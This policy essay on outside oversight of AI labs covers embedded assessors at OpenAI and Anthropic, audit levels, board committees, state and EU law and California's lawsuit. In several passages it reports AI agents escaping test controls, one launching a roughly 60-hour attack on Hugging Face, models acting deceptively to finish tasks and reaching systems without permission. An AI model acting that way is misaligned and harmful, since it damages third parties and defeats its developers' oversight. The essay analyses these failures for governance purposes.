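Apollo's publication rules are stricter about what employees say. Its terms, as quoted by thezvi, bar it from publishing information from a conversation with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo's team that a manager ignored an alarm. Apollo could publish this if it found the alarm in a log and could show what happened next. Otherwise it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited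 its conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, and the right to report a refusal makes it considerably better than silence. But logs record what software did more often than why a manager let it continue, so the rule most restricts evidence about people's decisions, which the August investigation also left out. OpenAI also gave Apollo a list of employees it may talk to. If anybody else approaches the team, Apollo has to inform the company before a substantive conversation. An unlisted employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem would therefore have to accept those managers learning about the conversation first. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over outside contacts.

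METR can set its own priorities within the training run OpenAI selected. In October it had proposed a much broader search for misbehaviour, with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depended on an agreement about its scope.

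Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second of about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results influence decisions to release a model. That would give an outsider a closer view of the kind of decision that went wrong with the GPT-4o update.

Goodfire's job looks more like contract work than oversight, as thezvi observed, because its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He also relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Goodfire's work could still make models safer, but a company that helps OpenAI improve its models, and that OpenAI might buy, is poorly placed to judge those models on the public's behalf.

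### What Altman had promised

On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the full pledge. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

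The November agreements fall short of that promise as worded. The engagements have end dates, unlike an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the first job Amodei described.

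Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to retract quietly. His colleague Mikita Balesni wrote that, in his last week at OpenAI, he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and had asked why this was necessary given what Altman had said. Both men are in dispute with OpenAI. Mother Jones, which reached a similar conclusion, disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. But the terms themselves support the criticism.

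OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to talk to employees not on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment. OpenAI may well have met that commitment, which was weaker than Altman's. A pilot is a reasonable way to begin, and Apollo's freedom to publish unfavourable findings is a real improvement on June. But the lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered so much less than Anthropic had a month earlier.

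### What Anthropic did with its own pledge

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed.

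Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague. This is the clearest difference from OpenAI, which has a list of approved employees.

These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that they should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. But two people quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

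METR has the highest of three levels of access at Anthropic. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has the lowest and needs permission to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty would find that standard hard to meet because, according to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards together.

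Redaction can keep much of the evidence from readers even when an assessor has seen a great deal. For its November report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, METR examined internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR said that readers had to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

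Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him arguing that publishing what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason to redact, and METR still published a conclusion awkward for a company calling for a slowdown. METR's project was separate from the embedded team and began earlier, so the new terms may produce fuller reports.

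### AVERI's four levels of assurance

"Third-party assessment" can describe anything from a week of remote tests to years inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale for it. The paper comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. At level 1, assessors examine one system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they see more private information, examine how the company is run as well as its models, and rely less on its word. Levels 3 and 4 are meant to rule out deception by the company, with greater confidence at level 4. Level 4 assessment is continuous and would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

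AVERI recommended level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced. METR's June evaluation fits level 1. The August investigation went deeper, but it covered one incident and used data that OpenAI had selected. The November agreements move towards level 2 in what they let assessors see, but not in how much of the company assessors examine. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to level 2. None of them is near level 3, because a company that wanted to deceive its assessors could choose which records to show them.

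The scale is most useful for comparing claims. If two companies both agree to pause, but one has a level 1 assessor and the other has a level 3 assessor, their promises are not equally credible. A level gives little information about who chose the assessor, so the scale can't replace the five questions.

### Investigators with a legal right of entry

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, can investigate air accidents without an invitation. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The law allows its investigators to enter an accident site, examine wreckage and inspect company records, and the board can issue subpoenas. It decides what to investigate and publishes its own conclusions. A different agency certifies aircraft, so the board has no earlier approval of its own to defend.

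The NTSB relies on industry for expertise too. It brings in the manufacturer and the airline as parties to an investigation, and their engineers help establish the facts but don't take part in the board's analysis. In June 2024 Boeing gave journalists non-public details about the investigation of a panel that blew off one of its 737 MAX 9 airliners. The board cut off Boeing's access to the information it was gathering and said it would use subpoenas to get any records it needed. In a similar dispute between an AI company and its outside assessors, the company could cut off the assessors' access.

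Even with legal access, investigators can only inspect records that exist. Boeing told the NTSB that it could not find any record of the work on the panel, and it had recorded over the security camera footage. The NTSB also can't order changes. It makes recommendations, which the aviation regulator has to answer but may reject.

US law also bars the board's reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to obstruct its investigations. METR had worried that a frank report would discourage companies from inviting investigators. A legal right of entry and this kind of protection would together ease that worry. In the Hugging Face case, investigators with the NTSB's powers could have decided how long to stay and questioned the staff who let the test continue on 27 June.

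The comparison works less well for prevention, since the NTSB mostly investigates after something has gone wrong. Anthropic prefers to compare its evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners watch for trouble before it happens, but they represent a regulator with legal powers, while six outside assessors at an AI company have only the powers in their contract.

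### Dependence, scarce expertise and security

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to dismiss to be a meaningful check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre where some of those employees also work. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable friendships would have to withdraw from an audit.

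METR partly addresses concerns about these ties by disclosing them and by publishing findings that companies would not have chosen to advertise. Anthropic has also required METR to keep what the embedded team sees from other METR staff, even those working with Anthropic on other projects. A company can still end the arrangement. An open letter signed by more than 200 researchers asked for full independence, broad access and protection for auditors against retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*.

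Stricter rules about friendships would leave even fewer qualified people. Those who understand frontier models well enough to find a hidden fault have mostly worked at the leading companies or alongside their staff. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", as quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. He still preferred six to none and wanted their number to grow as models become more capable.

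The companies' fear of leaks adds to the shortage. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because there are so few evaluators, this would leave some companies without a good evaluator. If the rule applied to whole evaluation organisations, it would also prevent comparisons like METR's assessment of four companies early in the year. A barrier between teams protects secrets with fewer drawbacks, provided that an organisation has enough staff for two teams.

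Outside testing can itself be dangerous. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of cyber evaluations at two outside testing partners. Every organisation that runs such tests therefore needs containment as good as the developer's. This is a strong argument for having assessors work on site, using company computers that stay in the building.

The risk of leaks is a weaker argument for having company staff watch the assessors at work, another measure the companies discussed. An escort may prevent a leak but can also discourage employees from speaking freely. In October, METR proposed private interviews with staff. Assessors could hold these in a closed room at the company without taking documents or equipment out of the building.

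## Who can order a stop: board committees, laws and the California lawsuit

Outside assessors can find faults and, within limits, publish them, but the terms that OpenAI and Anthropic have described do not let assessors stop a training run. An adviser can only warn, as Roger Boisjoly did before Challenger's launch. An inspector can demand records, and a court or regulator can punish a company that has broken a rule. Very few bodies can order a company to stop work before it harms anyone, and some of those can act only on a model already for sale.

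| Body or law | Strongest power | Does it reach unreleased models? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halting a release | Yes, though OpenAI has not published how far its authority over training goes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing directors, who can stop any work | Yes, but indirectly |
| California's SB 53 | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Yes, through planning and reporting duties |
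| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Yes, much as in California |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Outside audits, from 2028 | Depends on what auditors may examine |
| European Commission, since August 2026 | Restricting or withdrawing a model, and fines | Mostly not |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None in law | Only as far as companies choose |
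| A California court | An injunction | Yes, if the state proves its case |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has its present powers because of an agreement with California and Delaware. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, under the control of a nonprofit now called the OpenAI Foundation. California had investigated the plan for a year and a half. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would prioritise safety. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions to the two states. Under the most important one, directors deciding a question of safety or security may consider only OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

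The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board reviews how the company develops and releases models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's questions had delayed other models too, and that nobody at the company had resisted.

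Kolter's account is good evidence that the committee does more than advise. But the company accepted the requests he described, so nobody knows what would happen if executives refused one. OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, when or why. A week's delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence of independence than a delay to a flagship model that executives wanted to launch.

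The committee's authority over work before release is also unclear. It must approve company actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has published neither its interpretation of that phrase nor the document that defines the committee's powers. In July the important decisions were whether to stop a test and when to restart it. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had any part in them, or whether anyone had told it about earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

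Kolter is the only member of the nonprofit's board who is not also a director of the company, so everyone else on the committee supervises a business they also help to run. The agreements required OpenAI to appoint a second nonprofit-only director within a year, but it had not done so by September. It had added two people to both boards, each of whom runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

The members of OpenAI's committee work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The committee can say no, a power the Columbia investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to have, but without its own staff it probably depends on the company to tell it when there is something to refuse.

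### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic separated its overseers from the business more thoroughly but gave them less direct power. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect directors, and Anthropic designed the arrangement so that they would eventually choose a majority of the board. Those directors could order a halt or replace a chief executive who refused.

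The trustees can't order a halt, however. They would have to persuade the directors or appoint new ones, which takes far longer than most incidents last. The closest they have to a veto applies when Anthropic justifies a risk by pointing to its rivals, and Anthropic's executives decide whether a case relies on that argument. When the company described the Trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trustees' powers without the trustees' consent. That matters more in a company with public shareholders, who may have bought the shares only for the return.

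### State laws and what they reach

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

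SB 53 applies even to models that nobody outside the company can use. A developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. The state can seek a fine if the company breaks the rules, but the law gives no official the power to halt a run.

Its definition of a critical incident may also exclude many serious ones. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July attack qualified.

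SB 53's whistleblower protections provide part of what the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked for in 2024. The law protects employees who report a reasonable belief that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and pass reports to senior officers and directors.

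But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and only when they report to certain people, mainly the attorney general, federal authorities and managers or colleagues with the power to act. The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about unmonitored tests chose recipients on this list. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on it, so the law would do little to help someone dismissed over contacts like Tomek Korbak's.

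New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have applied that standard first, and a court only later. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's, including in how it treats internal use. New York gives developers less time than California to report an incident, 72 hours, and creates a state office to oversee them.

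Illinois relies more on inspection. SB 315 requires outside audits from 2028, and their value will depend on the standard auditors use. If that standard is a company's own framework, the audit will be no broader than the framework. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework mostly for models used outside the company, so an auditor who checked only compliance with that document might never examine an experiment like the one in July.

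### The European Commission

The European Commission can stop a company from selling a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*), a tenth of California's threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents about such models, evaluate the models itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

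The Act's weakness is that it generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption is not complete, because a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe must still consider risks that arise during its development. But the prototype that led the July attack was never meant for sale, so the power to withdraw a product from the market would have been little use against it.

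### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. Under the accord, companies are to set up bodies that could advise, inspect or stop work, but the government gains none of those powers.

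Kierans and colleagues argue that American negligence law already gives voluntary promises some force, because judges ask what a reasonable company would have done. In a 1932 case, the owner of a tugboat was liable for lost cargo because the boat had no working radio, although tugboats commonly went without one. A radio cost little compared with the cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could treat a standard accepted by six leading companies as evidence of what reasonable care requires. But a negligence suit helps only after someone has suffered harm, and a company can't fully compensate victims for a loss larger than everything it owns.

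### California's case against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He had announced a formal investigation of the July attack in August and served a subpoena on 29 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena is stronger than METR's invitation because the state can ask a judge to enforce it, but it doesn't guarantee quick answers. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and would not describe all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has dealt with his office constructively.

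One of the state's two legal claims relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He also alleges that the company let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the examples include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

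The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm outweighs the social value of testing done unsafely. In 2017 an appeals court upheld most of a public nuisance judgment California had won against companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta similarly stresses that OpenAI knew what its models could do. But the lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas much of the harm he describes has not happened yet.

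Bonta alleges that the July attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He argues that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively to finish a task, removed their safeguards for testing, and used a flawed environment without proper oversight. He says the company then "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped, and carried on against its own policies.

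OpenAI's technical report supports several of these facts, including the missing safeguards and monitors and the alert that staff received on 27 June. The inference about culture is less certain. Ignoring a warning would suggest that OpenAI had the wrong priorities, but it could have missed one because of confusion over who was responsible. The strongest evidence for Bonta's version would be the executives' reported reply that tests had to move as fast as possible to meet release dates. But he may not need to prove anything about culture, because a court can decide whether OpenAI's public statements were misleading, and whether its testing endangered the public, without explaining why staff behaved as they did.

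According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK rightly cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control might be an agent briefly reaching a website it should not have, or hundreds of agents attacking another company. Readers also can't infer much from the total about how often control fails unless OpenAI reveals how many tests it ran and how thoroughly it searched them.

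### What the court could order

Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The defendants are the company and the nonprofit whose committee is supposed to oversee it. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two together would owe at most $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a trivial sum for OpenAI. Judges can also count each person a misleading statement reached as a violation, and a million such people would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion for each defendant.

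An injunction would probably matter more than the money, because a judge could forbid certain tests until OpenAI met specified conditions, and could punish the company for contempt if it ran them anyway. An injunction could therefore stop work on unreleased models, but California must persuade a judge to grant one, and no court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. The point that other companies had similar accidents is fair, but it may be a weak legal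 defence, since the owner of the tugboat could also say that others did the same. California has not pleaded negligence, but a widespread practice can still be unfair to the public.

The case may discourage disclosure. OpenAI published a detailed account of its failures, and the state can now use it against the company. Other developers may decide to write less. AI companies have nothing like the legal protection that covers air accident reports. But a company that could avoid lawsuits by publishing a report whose contents it chose would have little to fear from the next accident.

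Eight other states have asked for a broader stop. In October they filed separate suits in their own courts, mainly over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and vulnerable adults. According to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they also want OpenAI barred from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. A state judge may doubt that a consumer protection case about a chatbot's alleged harm to users justifies restricting the automation of AI research. The judge would also have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, which researchers have not agreed on.

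### A federal power to block a model

The US government has already taken models out of use without a law written for this. Export controls stopped access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, and the company restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Officials could act quickly, but they had no published standard for when a model was too dangerous or what would make it acceptable again.

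Six weeks before Dario Amodei's November call for regulators who could block training, Politico published a much more cautious draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the leading developers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the test for stopping a model was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

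Even then, Commerce would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for a stop order, and Wiblin says it would have had to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. Each order would have lasted 45 days, and Commerce would have had to prove its case again for every renewal, so keeping a dangerous model switched off for a year would have taken nine orders.

The word "imminent" may have been the largest obstacle to getting an order. Suppose experts agree that a training run has a 10% chance of producing a model that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, twenty times the draft's threshold. A judge could still refuse an order, because the deaths are unlikely and might be months away. Wiblin doubted that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly have qualified.

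The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central to the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Wiblin found another clause that listed the power to halt an imminently dangerous model among the powers states would lose. The clause had no effect as written because it wasn't connected to the part of the bill that removed state powers, but he thought it was obviously meant to take that power away.

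Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it already was (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). He preferred the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require embedded evaluators and let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. OpenAI backed that bill, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called Anthropic's draft "astonishingly bad".

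Charlie Bullock, who studies AI law, was less critical of the draft in comments that thezvi reprinted in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He thought it was fairly reasonable and gave auditors better access to information than FRONTIER did, though its emergency shutdown power was weaker. He could also see why someone who took safety seriously might want a weaker power, since a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily abuse a strong one. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Trump administration all year, so it had practical as well as principled reasons to worry about this.

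Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft bill in a reply quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft left out some of the company's wishes, including Amodei's ideas about pacing, which were too new to put into legal language. The damage threshold came from California law. He argued that a power to halt models needed protection from abuse, but that the bar could not be "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He also promised clearer wording on what states could still regulate, including a developer's ability to shut a model down.

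He also wrote that the draft would leave the government's export controls and other national security powers in place. This matters for Hashim's charge because the government could still have done what it did in June. But the draft reportedly bans any other federal agency from independently halting a model's development, deployment or internal use. If a court read that ban broadly, the June stop might have become illegal.

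The best feature of the Cimino draft was that it would have let a court halt a company's internal use of a model. thezvi, otherwise a harsh critic, called this a big improvement because earlier proposals covered only release, which left a huge hole. The draft therefore covered more of the development process than the FRONTIER Act seems to, but provided a weaker power to stop it. The Hugging Face attack probably would not have met the draft's test, since it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

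No court could have interrupted that attack. The draft gave evaluators up to 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, and the attack lasted about 60 hours. The company's own staff or an automatic shutdown should stop agents that have already escaped. A legal power is better suited to decisions that can wait a few days, such as whether a company may restart its tests after an escape.

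Cimino offered federal workplace safety law as a comparison. Under that law, a judge can order an employer to remove an imminent danger before hearing the employer's side, but that first order expires within five days. A similar rule for AI would let the government pause a model on limited evidence but require a stronger case for a longer pause. thezvi thinks workplace dangers are a poor guide to a technology whose mistakes may be irreversible, though he also wants the stop to come before the argument.

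Wiblin suggested letting state attorneys general petition the same court, so that a halt would not depend on one cabinet member. A judge would still protect companies from a vindictive official. Anthropic told its critics that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), but when Wiblin wrote, the changes it had described gave states no power of their own to stop training or deployment.
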